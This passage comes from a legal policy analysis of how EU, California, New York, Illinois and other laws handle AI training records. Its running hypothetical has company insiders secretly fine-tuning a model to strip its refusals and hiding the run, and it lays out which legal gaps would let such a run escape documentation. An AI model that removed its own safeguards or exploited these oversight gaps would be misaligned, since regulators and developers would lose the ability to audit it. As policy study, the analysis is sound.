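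California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification of them, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 53 has no rule like the EU Code's on keeping information about incidents.

### False statements, and the five-year rule

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

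This rule covers public and official statements much better than run logs. If an engineer gave the hidden job a misleading name in the scheduler, it would be hard to treat that name as the developer's statement about catastrophic risk. If the company later told the state that nobody had removed the safeguards from its models, the law would prohibit that false statement. Even then, the company might have a defence if the employee who signed the statement had checked the scheduler and reasonably believed the statement was true.

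SB 53's only duty to keep records is in its subdivision on redactions. Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and "retain the unredacted information for five years".

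The law doesn't specify when the five years begin, though the natural reading is the date of publication. The rule is narrow because it covers only information redacted from the document. A developer that redacts nothing has nothing to keep, and one that prefers not to keep sensitive details can leave them out of the document altogether. The rule also doesn't cover the evidence behind the redacted information. A company that redacted a sentence about how many training runs it had reviewed would have to keep the sentence until about 2031, but could delete the logs of those runs the next day.

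Only the developer holds the redacted text, and the developer has no duty to deposit a copy or a hash of it. Someone rewriting a redacted paragraph two years later would have to make it fit the published text around it, but that is a slight obstacle at most.

### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

California nearly enacted a much more demanding law in 2024. SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, passed the legislature that August. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, and to some expensive fine-tuned versions. Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it selected models by cost and size, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings.

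SB 1047 would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety and security protocol, with the dates of all revisions, for as long as the model was available plus five years. For the same period, they would have had to keep information on their safety tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. This standard is demanding because an outsider can't repeat a test without knowing exactly which version of the model the developer tested. An investigator could have used these records to check run logs against some fixed points in the model's history, though the records are not run logs themselves.

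From 2026, an independent auditor would have assessed the developer's internal controls each year and checked whether it complied with the bill's safety duties. The attorney general could have obtained the unredacted protocol and audit report.

SB 1047 also had a rule for companies that rent out large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer, record the IP addresses and times of its access, and keep records of its own compliance for seven years. This would have created a second record outside the developer's control, which the later state laws do not require. The rule would not have covered the hidden run, which is far too small, or developers that train on their own machines.

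Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began with some of the same ideas. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version required annual third-party audits from January 2030, with a summary for the attorney general within 30 days. It also required a safety protocol that described the developer's testing procedures "in specific detail". Legislators removed the audit requirement and replaced the protocol with the current framework, which describes how a developer "approaches" each topic.

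### New York: what the March amendment removed

New York's RAISE Act was similarly cut back after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. The record-keeping rules in the December 2025 version came from SB 1047. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol and keep the unredacted text, with revision dates, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. It had to keep records of its tests and their results for the same period, in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the tests.

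Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes a memorandum in which the governor objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". That objection doesn't obviously explain why the amendment removed the retention rules, which were among the more specific parts of the bill. The wish to match California is a better explanation.

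The amendment, as the New York State Senate publishes it, replaces the original article with a new one that drops the long retention duties for protocols and test records. The remaining retention duty, worded almost exactly like California's redaction rule, requires a developer that redacts part of a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years.

If a developer deployed a model in March 2027 and withdrew it in March 2030, the first version would have required it to keep the protocol and test records until March 2035. The final version requires it to keep the redacted parts of the framework until about March 2032 and allows it to delete the test records at any time.

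The amendment also narrowed other provisions that could have exposed a secret training run. According to the National Law Review, the original definition of a safety incident included unauthorised use of a frontier model and the critical failure of controls, "including controls limiting ability to modify a frontier model". Such an event counted only if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but a company that discovered the hidden variant would have had to consider whether to report it. The final law uses California's definition, under which unauthorised modification of the weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

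The first version prohibited developers from knowingly making false statements or omissions in documents produced under the act. The final rule on false statements no longer mentions omissions, but it is stricter in one respect, because the state need not show that the developer knew the statement was false. The developer has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

Officials also lost some access. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the original act would have let the attorney general see the unredacted protocol. New York's final framework and transparency report requirements are nearly the same as California's. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical, but New York's text requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic,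 which gives an official slightly more reason to complain about a vague framework.

### The new office and its rule-making power

New York's main addition to the Californian model is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large developers must send the office summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another schedule that the office agrees to. In California, the developer alone chooses the schedule. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has.

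Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership or other reported details change. It contains the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but no information about how the company trains its models.

The office may adopt rules to implement the act, and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would facilitate safety and transparency. The act's examples include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending frameworks to the office.

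It is uncertain whether this power extends to run logs, because the clause mentions reporting and publication but not creating or keeping records. A rule requiring every developer to log every training run could therefore be challenged as a new duty that the legislature never enacted. The office could more easily defend a rule requiring large developers to report how many training runs started from a deployed model's weights, or to file a hash of their run logs every quarter, because both are reports. The hash would not reveal the logs' contents, but the office could compare it with a log that the developer produced later. This would work only if the developer had logged the run, and the office would still have to show a connection to catastrophic risk, the subject of the act.

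The act was originally due to take effect 90 days after it became law, but the amendment moved the date to 1 January 2027.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Capitol News Illinois reported that its sponsors had modelled it on the Californian and New York laws. It repeats most of SB 53, including the framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries, ban on false statements and five-year redaction rule. It also requires somebody outside the company to check compliance. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither of the other states requires independent audits.

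A large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with financial audits.

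The audit covers the section of the act on the framework and related duties, but not the section on incident reports. The auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The report must include the auditor's methods, the nature of the information reviewed, and the lead auditor's signature. Much of this list closely follows the list in SB 1047.

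Another law firm, Cooley, describes the audits in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. That description fits the assessment of internal controls. But the auditor applies a standard that the developer largely wrote itself, so an undemanding framework makes the audit easier to pass.

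Auditors could obtain run logs indirectly, through their right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. If the framework describes how the developer prevents unauthorised modification of its weights, an auditor could reasonably ask for the log of access to the weights and the approvals for that access.

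A common way to audit such records is to pick entries from a log and check that each has a proper approval. This can expose logged runs that lacked approval, but it cannot detect runs missing from the log. To find those, the auditor would have to start from the cluster's computing time or the files in storage and look for matching log entries. The statute calls for generally accepted auditing standards and best practices but does not specify a method.

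To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or safety, the developer may also require the auditor to read material on its premises and forbid note-taking, copying or keeping documents. These precautions are understandable, since the files are among the most valuable in the industry, but they mean that an auditor who reads a run log in 2028 may have no copy to compare with the version the developer shows in 2029. Keeping a hash of each log would let the auditor detect changes without exposing the contents, but the act doesn't require developers to allow it.

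The audit report itself is better protected. The developer must keep an unredacted copy "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years", which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) interprets as the life of the model plus five years. Taken literally, "a frontier model" could be any frontier model, so a company that always had one deployed could never discard a report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. This would be the hardest to alter of all the records the three laws require, because an outsider signs it and other people soon have most of the text.

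The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a framework begins a year later, on the same day as the audits. The first auditors should still have frameworks to examine, because the largest developers already publish them under California law.

### California's training-data law

AB 2013, which Newsom signed in 2024, is the one state law here that deals directly with training. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data online before making a system available to Californians. It has applied since January 2026 and covers systems released since January 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists its twelve topics, which include:

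- the sources or owners of the datasets and how they serve the system's purpose;
- the kinds and number of data points, for which ranges are acceptable;
- whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it;
- how and why the developer cleaned or processed the data;
- when it collected the data and first used it, and whether it used synthetic data.

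The law has no size threshold, so it applies to far more companies than SB 53. It applies again after a substantial update, including one made by retraining or fine-tuning. It covers only systems available to the public, so it doesn't apply to a model that only a few insiders can use.

Developers have interpreted "high-level" loosely. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all the company's systems into broad categories, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and gives about 2018 as the start of collection. No one could use such a summary to tell one training run from another. The law sets no period for keeping old summaries or the records behind them.

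### The constitutional challenge

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of Grok, objected even to this amount of disclosure and sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's description of AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The case matters beyond California because developers could raise the same objections to any duty to publish information about training.

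xAI's free-speech argument is that the First Amendment protects a company from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. California replies that the summaries are factual disclosures about a product, like many that sellers already make, and that a more lenient test applies. It argues that they help people compare systems and work out where a system's biases and limits might come from. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state. In its brief, summarised in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about these systems and that transparency laws can break this monopoly.

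xAI argues that the law takes its property by forcing it to publish trade secrets, which lose their value once public. The Constitution forbids taking property without compensation. The company says even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California answers that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. xAI also argues that the statute is too vague for a developer to know how much detail is enough.

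Each side's position has an awkward consequence. If the law is as vague as xAI contends, a developer can comply with a few general paragraphs, as OpenAI has apparently tried to do, without putting many secrets at risk. But the more general California says the summaries may be, the harder it is to believe that they help consumers choose. At the appeal hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. That seems the right question, since the statute's topics are open-ended.

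In March 2026, federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Loring (2026), a lawyer at Jones Walker, stresses that this ruling on emergency relief did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard argument on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. The district court has paused its proceedings until the appeal ends, and the law remains in force.

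A related ruling hints at how the Ninth Circuit may think. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that in November the court let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reporting on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. If the court is more comfortable with required disclosure of facts about a company's own operations than of forecasts, AB 2013 looks fairly safe. SB 53's published risk assessments might be more vulnerable to challenge, because they are largely judgements about what a model could do.

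Duties to keep run logs would be easier to defend against constitutional objections than either. A company that stores a log and shows it to nobody has not published a message or lost a secret. Confidential filing with a regulator is a harder case, but the company loses much less than it would by posting the log on a public website, and California and New York already exempt internal-use summaries from their public-records laws. The constitutional objections therefore apply mainly to public disclosure, which does the least for a log's integrity.

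### Attempts to override the states

Congress could override much of this state law through pre-emption, the principle that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, but it has not yet done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican lawmakers tried again that November with language to block enforcement of such laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

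Government Technology reported in December 2025 that a White House executive order then put states at risk of losing federal broadband funds if they did not comply with its limits on AI regulation. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act that month, and Pritzker signed SB 315 the following July.

The most developed proposal is the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026). Tech Times (2026) reports that the override concerns laws on AI development, which would presumably include SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. In exchange, the largest developers would undergo audits twice a year. The federal government would license and oversee the auditors (DLA Piper, 2026).

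That exchange might be a good one if training records were the only concern. The state laws require developers to keep very little, and licensed auditors who came twice a year could see more than Illinois's annual auditor. But the states would lose their laws for three years whether or not the federal audits worked. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

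By September 2026, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written after the midterm elections, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of their own. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois can accept federal compliance in place of its whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. Developers that met a weaker federal standard would therefore still have to follow the Illinois act unless Congress expressly overrode it.

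The table below leaves out incident reports and registration forms. None of the records in it is a run log.

| Law | Record | Retention period | Recipient | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Unredacted safety protocol and audit report | While the model is available, plus 5 years | Attorney general; public gets redacted copies | Never (vetoed September 2024) |
| SB 1047, California | Safety tests and results | While the model is available, plus 5 years | None by default | Never (vetoed September 2024) |
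| SB 53, California | Framework and transparency report | 5 years, for redacted text only | Public | January 2026 |
| SB 53, California | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | None | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| AB 2013, California | Summary of training data | None | Public | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 version | Unredacted safety protocol | While the model is deployed, plus 5 years | Attorney general; public gets a redacted copy | Replaced in March 2026 |
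| RAISE Act, December 2025 version | Safety tests and results | While the model is deployed, plus 5 years | None by default | Replaced in March 2026 |
| RAISE Act, amended | Framework and transparency report | 5 years, for redacted text only | Public | January 2027 |
| RAISE Act, amended | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
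| SB 315, Illinois | Framework and transparency report | 5 years, for redacted text only | Public | January 2027 (report); January 2028 (framework) |
| SB 315, Illinois | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | None | Emergency Management Agency | January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Independent audit report | While a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years | Public, Emergency Management Agency and attorney general, all redacted | January 2028 |

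## Which training runs escape these duties?

Most of the duties described so far begin when a developer releases a model. A legislature could instead make them begin when a training run starts or passes a certain size. The choice matters for records because months can pass between training and release, and some models are never released. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. A duty that starts on release day does not stop a company from deleting run logs during those months, provided it can still write the description afterwards.

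### What counts as release in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a provider has to document a model's training once it places the model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a provider can do this through a download, a cloud service, an application that contains the model, or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model). The duty therefore covers the main training runs behind a released model. Abandoned runs and discarded variants mostly escape it, because the documentation describes the model that resulted.

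Some released models are outside the duties, at least for now. Under its guidelines, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Providers also have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

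The Act excludes research in three places, with different wording each time:

- Article 3(63) says that a model used for research, development or prototyping before its provider places it on the market is not a general-purpose AI model.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on a model or system before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU.
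- Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a developer builds and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development".

The exclusions in Articles 3(63) and 2(8) end when a model is released or used, but the scientific research exclusion has no end date, so the breadth of that exclusion matters most. Pistillo reads it narrowly, by analogy with the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats scientific research as small-scale work under controlled conditions, separate from research aimed at developing or improving a product. On this reading, the Act covers a model that a company uses to build better models, but probably excludes a "model organism", which researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour.

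The analogy is sensible, but a court need not follow a regulation on chemicals. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the same argument but accepts that the Commission might extend the exclusion to research on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider. If it did, a company could try to present a very large internal project as science.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. A system that also has civilian uses therefore stays within the Act. The clause refers to systems and does not mention general-purpose models, so it is unclear whether a developer that sells a model to the public and a modified version to a defence ministry may leave the modified version out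 of the model's documentation.

The open-source exemption is easier to apply. The provider must release the model free of charge under a licence that lets anyone use, change and distribute it, and must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. It then need not prepare technical documentation for authorities or downstream companies. A non-EU provider also need not appoint an authorised representative, who would otherwise have to keep a copy of the documentation for ten years. The provider must still publish the training summary and adopt a copyright policy. Models with systemic risk, including the most powerful open models, do not qualify for the exemption.

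### A model that never leaves the company

The law is unsettled on whether a developer can avoid the Act by keeping a powerful model to itself. The most relevant text is a recital in the Act's preamble, reproduced in full on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97* page. It says that the duties apply once a provider has placed a model on the market, but not to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. However, it also says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) interprets this to mean that the exception for internal use does not cover models with systemic risk.

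It is still unclear how a model with no outside users could count as placed on the market. Pistillo considers stretching the phrase to include use in the provider's own business, but concedes that this strains its natural meaning. The better argument relies on another sentence of the recital, under which a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into the provider's own AI system and puts that system into service. Model weights are of little use without an interface and tools, so almost any serious internal use would involve a system.

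There are two good replies. The first is that Article 2 applies the Act to anyone "putting into service AI systems", but to general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Both phrases appear in the same sentence, so legislators presumably intended the difference, and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. The second is that the definition of putting into service refers to the provider's own use "in the Union", so a company that let only its Californian staff use a model could argue that it had never put anything into service in Europe. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. That might include a model whose research results the company sends to an office in Dublin, but the clause again refers to systems rather than general-purpose models.

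Apollo Research calls coverage an open question. The case for it looks fairly strong for a model with systemic risk that EU staff use every day, and weak for one with no connection to Europe.

### When a changed model is still the same model

The hidden run in the earlier example starts from a model already on the market, so the doubts about unreleased models matter less than whether the fine-tuned variant is legally a new model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, later changes by the original provider, including fine-tuning, are part of the same model's lifecycle and never create a new model.

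Under this rule, the insiders cannot easily say that the variant from their hidden run is a separate, unreleased model to which the Act doesn't yet apply. But the run also doesn't oblige the company to send a new notification or start a new set of documents, because it is a change to a model that the AI Office already knows about.

Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, about 5,000 times the size of the hidden run. A contractor or customer who obtained the weights and removed the refusals with a run that small would therefore not become a provider. Even above the threshold, the European Commission requires a modifier to document only its own changes and the new training data. The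 threshold is high to spare the many businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed.

The Act's notification duty comes closest to being triggered by training. A provider must notify the Commission no later than two weeks after a model passes the threshold for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will pass it. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says that providers must notify when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. A company has to reserve its computing power in advance, so it will often know before the run begins that the model will pass the threshold.

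Even the duty to notify may depend on release. The FAQ at one point describes it as covering models "to be placed on the EU market", which would exclude a model that the company always meant to keep to itself. A notification also discloses only that a model exists, and does not include its run logs. The regulator does at least receive a copy of the notification. Providers must file it through a platform that, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, ensures the integrity and authenticity of what they send.

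### Who is outside the state laws

The 400-billion-parameter model was trained with too little compute to fall under the three state laws, and it would take about 27,000 runs like the hidden one to bring it under them. If the developer's next model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a copy fine-tuned to remove its refusals would also be a frontier model, however short the fine-tuning run, because the state laws add the compute used for fine-tuning to that of the original training.

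Developers can avoid these duties through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the final version does not, according to MultiState. An insider who distilled the refusal-free variant might therefore end up with a smaller model that the law doesn't cover but that keeps much of the larger model's ability.

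In California, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model, but that status brings few duties before release. The transparency report is due only on deployment, and the legal definition of "deploy" excludes transfers to third parties that are mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The company could therefore send the model to an outside testing firm without publishing a report.

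The revenue test exempts more training runs from some of these duties. A well-funded laboratory with no product might train a model above the threshold and have almost no revenue. It would have to report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not need a framework or have to send summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state. If it never deployed the model, it would have no routine filing to make under SB 53.

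For large developers, the internal-use provisions cover unreleased models, though their scope is somewhat open to interpretation. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". A variant that five executives use may not count as extensive use. The separate duty to manage catastrophic risk from internal use doesn't require that use to be extensive, so an official would have a better argument that it covers such a variant.

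The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research. MultiState finds neither limit in California's law, and suggests that the territorial limit may protect New York's law against the claim that it regulates business in other states. The Illinois act also covers only developers with some connection to the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

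California and New York partly exempt work for the federal government. Their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude risk from the federal government's lawful activity, so a developer could leave an agency's lawful use of a model out of its assessments. California's act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A contract that required secrecy about a modified model could therefore override a duty to tell the state about it. The developer would still have to comply with the rest of the act, and the exception wouldn't help insiders who had no such contract.

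These limits may change. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. One factor it must consider is whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. At present, outsiders mostly can't, because the developer has the compute figures.

### The hidden run under each law

The table applies each law to the hidden run, assuming a large developer whose released model is above the relevant threshold.

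| Law | Must the developer document the run? | Must it report the run? | What is arguable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not by name; the documentation must describe fine-tuning measures | No separate notification | Whether "up-to-date" documentation has to mention an internal variant |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Yes, if the variant is a version in use | Yes, in an update to the Model Report | Whether the run alone requires an early update |
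| California SB 53 | No | Only through a summary of an internal-use assessment, if the company made one | Whether the company's framework required an assessment |
| California AB 2013 | No, because the public cannot use the variant | No | Very little |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | As in California | As in California, and whether the model has a link to New York |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | No | As in California | Whether an auditor could demand the run log from 2028 |

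The EU row is the hardest to settle. The model has systemic risk and is on the market, so the provider's duties clearly continue. The company's lawyer might still invoke the exclusion for scientific research and describe the variant as a tool for studying misuse. That argument would be reasonable if a safety team had made, tested and deleted the variant. It fails if executives also used the variant to draft propaganda, because research was then not the sole purpose. But the scheduler's entry would look the same in both cases, and the people who know the purpose have a reason to misstate it.

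### Rules that attach to training itself

The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty that started with training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry. Companies developing or intending to develop the most powerful models had to tell the government about current and planned training, how they protected the training process, who owned and held the weights, and how the models performed in red-team tests. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations, which the state laws now use, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

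In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make this reporting regular. Every quarter, a company would have told the department whether it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the proposal.

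Under the scheme, officials would have had some knowledge of a model before its release, and even of one that the developer never released. The developer would probably not have had to report the hidden run separately, because the quarterly notice depended on the size of a single run. Officials could perhaps have asked about later modifications, because the order covered "activities" related to training in general. But they would have had to rely on the company's answers, because the scheme required reports and did not require anyone to create run logs.

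South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses cumulative training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations set by decree. Developers of systems above it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's lifecycle, and submit the results to the science ministry. Separate rules apply to "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, energy and hiring. Companies in those fields must prepare to give an overview of the training data, as far as is technically possible, and must create and keep compiled documentation of what they did to make the system safe and reliable. The act defines a developer as someone who develops AI and provides it, so it is unclear whether the act covers a model that stays inside the company. It excludes systems used only for defence or national security.

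China requires more detail about data. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers under inspection to explain the sources, scale and types of their training data, their labelling rules, and how their algorithms work. A national standard in force since November 2025 describes the supporting paperwork: licences for open datasets, collection records for data the company gathered itself, and contracts for data it bought. The standard is formally voluntary, but companies have good reason to follow it when they seek approval for a public service.

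These documents would let a Chinese regulator check where a dataset came from, which the EU's 300-word account of data collection would not. But the Interim Measures do not apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They would not cover the insiders' variant, and the data records for the public model would not show how many times someone had retrained it.

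### The dispute over unreleased models

The main argument for extending the duties to internal models is that companies often keep their most capable models in-house. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Companies also use internal models to help build their successors. If the EU AI Act excluded these models, it could cover an internal system built on a modest, specialised model but exempt one built on a far more powerful general-purpose model, which would fit poorly with the law's focus on risk.

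Another argument against starting record-keeping duties at release is that the people with the strongest motive to hide a training run are those who never intend to release the resulting model. They could avoid the duty entirely by not releasing it.

The opposing argument is that these duties would burden ordinary research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that a researcher must first work out whether a project involves a system or model that the Act regulates, which is already a fairly difficult legal task. Laboratories train many models that they discard within days. Safety researchers in particular train models with hidden objectives or planted backdoors to test whether audits can expose them and further training can remove them. If each of these models needed a risk assessment and a formal description, researchers would train fewer of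 them and do less of the research that makes models safer.

A lower compute threshold would not resolve this. A university group that trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 400 billion tokens would use 6 × 10^9 × (4 × 10^11) = 2.4 × 10^21 operations, the same number as the hidden run. Any threshold low enough to catch the insiders would also catch the university, whose model would be far too weak to help with a serious crime. The starting weights distinguish the two runs much better than compute does, because the insiders began with one of the most capable models in the world.

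The objection about cost also depends on what the law would require for each run. It would be absurd to require Annex XI documentation for every discarded experiment. But a scheduler can already record the user, the time and the starting weights, and keeping that entry would cost very little by comparison. Researchers also wouldn't have to decide first whether an experiment was science or product development.

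## What can regulators demand to see, and what have they asked for so far?

The European Commission has wider powers to examine AI models than any US state. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, test the model, and require the provider to withdraw it from the market. Officials in California and New York rely mostly on general powers to subpoena records that predate their states' AI laws. No regulator appears to have asked a developer for its run logs yet.

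### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may request the documentation that a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, along with "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 91*). The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. National authorities cannot send such requests, but the European Commission says they can ask the AI Office to send one for them.

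The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the preferred first step. The AI Office may use its formal powers if these dialogues are not sufficient. Dialogue takes less effort for everyone and probably gets better explanations. It also lets a company learn what interests officials before they make a formal request.

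If the AI Office suspected the hidden run in the earlier example, it could ask for the scheduler's list of every job since the model's release that started from the released weights, with the user, the time and the place where the job saved its output. Article 91 seems to allow this request. It mentions "additional information" separately from compiled documentation, so the phrase has to mean something else. Officials can also hardly judge whether a description of fine-tuning is complete without knowing what fine-tuning took place.

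The company's best reply would be that the information isn't "necessary". EU competition law has a similar requirement, and in 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a long questionnaire that the Commission had sent to the cement maker HeidelbergCement, because the Commission's reasons were too vague to judge whether it needed the answers. A demand for every log a developer holds, with no stated suspicion, could fail in the same way. The regulator would find it much easier to defend a demand for the jobs that started from one model's weights over three months.

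Under competition law, the Commission can make a company hand over existing documents that prove an infringement, but since the *Orkem* judgment of 1989 it has not been able to make the company admit one. If the courts apply the same rule to AI developers, the AI Office could obtain a job history more easily than an answer to the question "Did you remove the model's refusals?"

None of this helps if the company has already deleted the log, which the Act allows. Even if the log survives, the company's own staff will export it, and the Commission can't tell from the exported table alone whether a row is missing. Article 91 also applies only to the model's provider, so the Commission can't use it to get invoices from the cloud company that rented out the machines.

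### Secrecy and deletion

Article 78 requires officials to keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential, but a developer can't refuse a request merely because the material is secret. The article also allows officials to request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and using their powers, and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

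The deletion rule makes sense for security, because an office that kept every leading developer's job histories and source code would be an attractive target for spies. But it makes the AI Office less useful as a holder of second copies. If officials obtained a log in 2027, closed their inquiry and deleted the file, they would have nothing to compare with the version the company produced in 2030. They could keep a hash of the log, but no rule requires them to.

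### Testing the model

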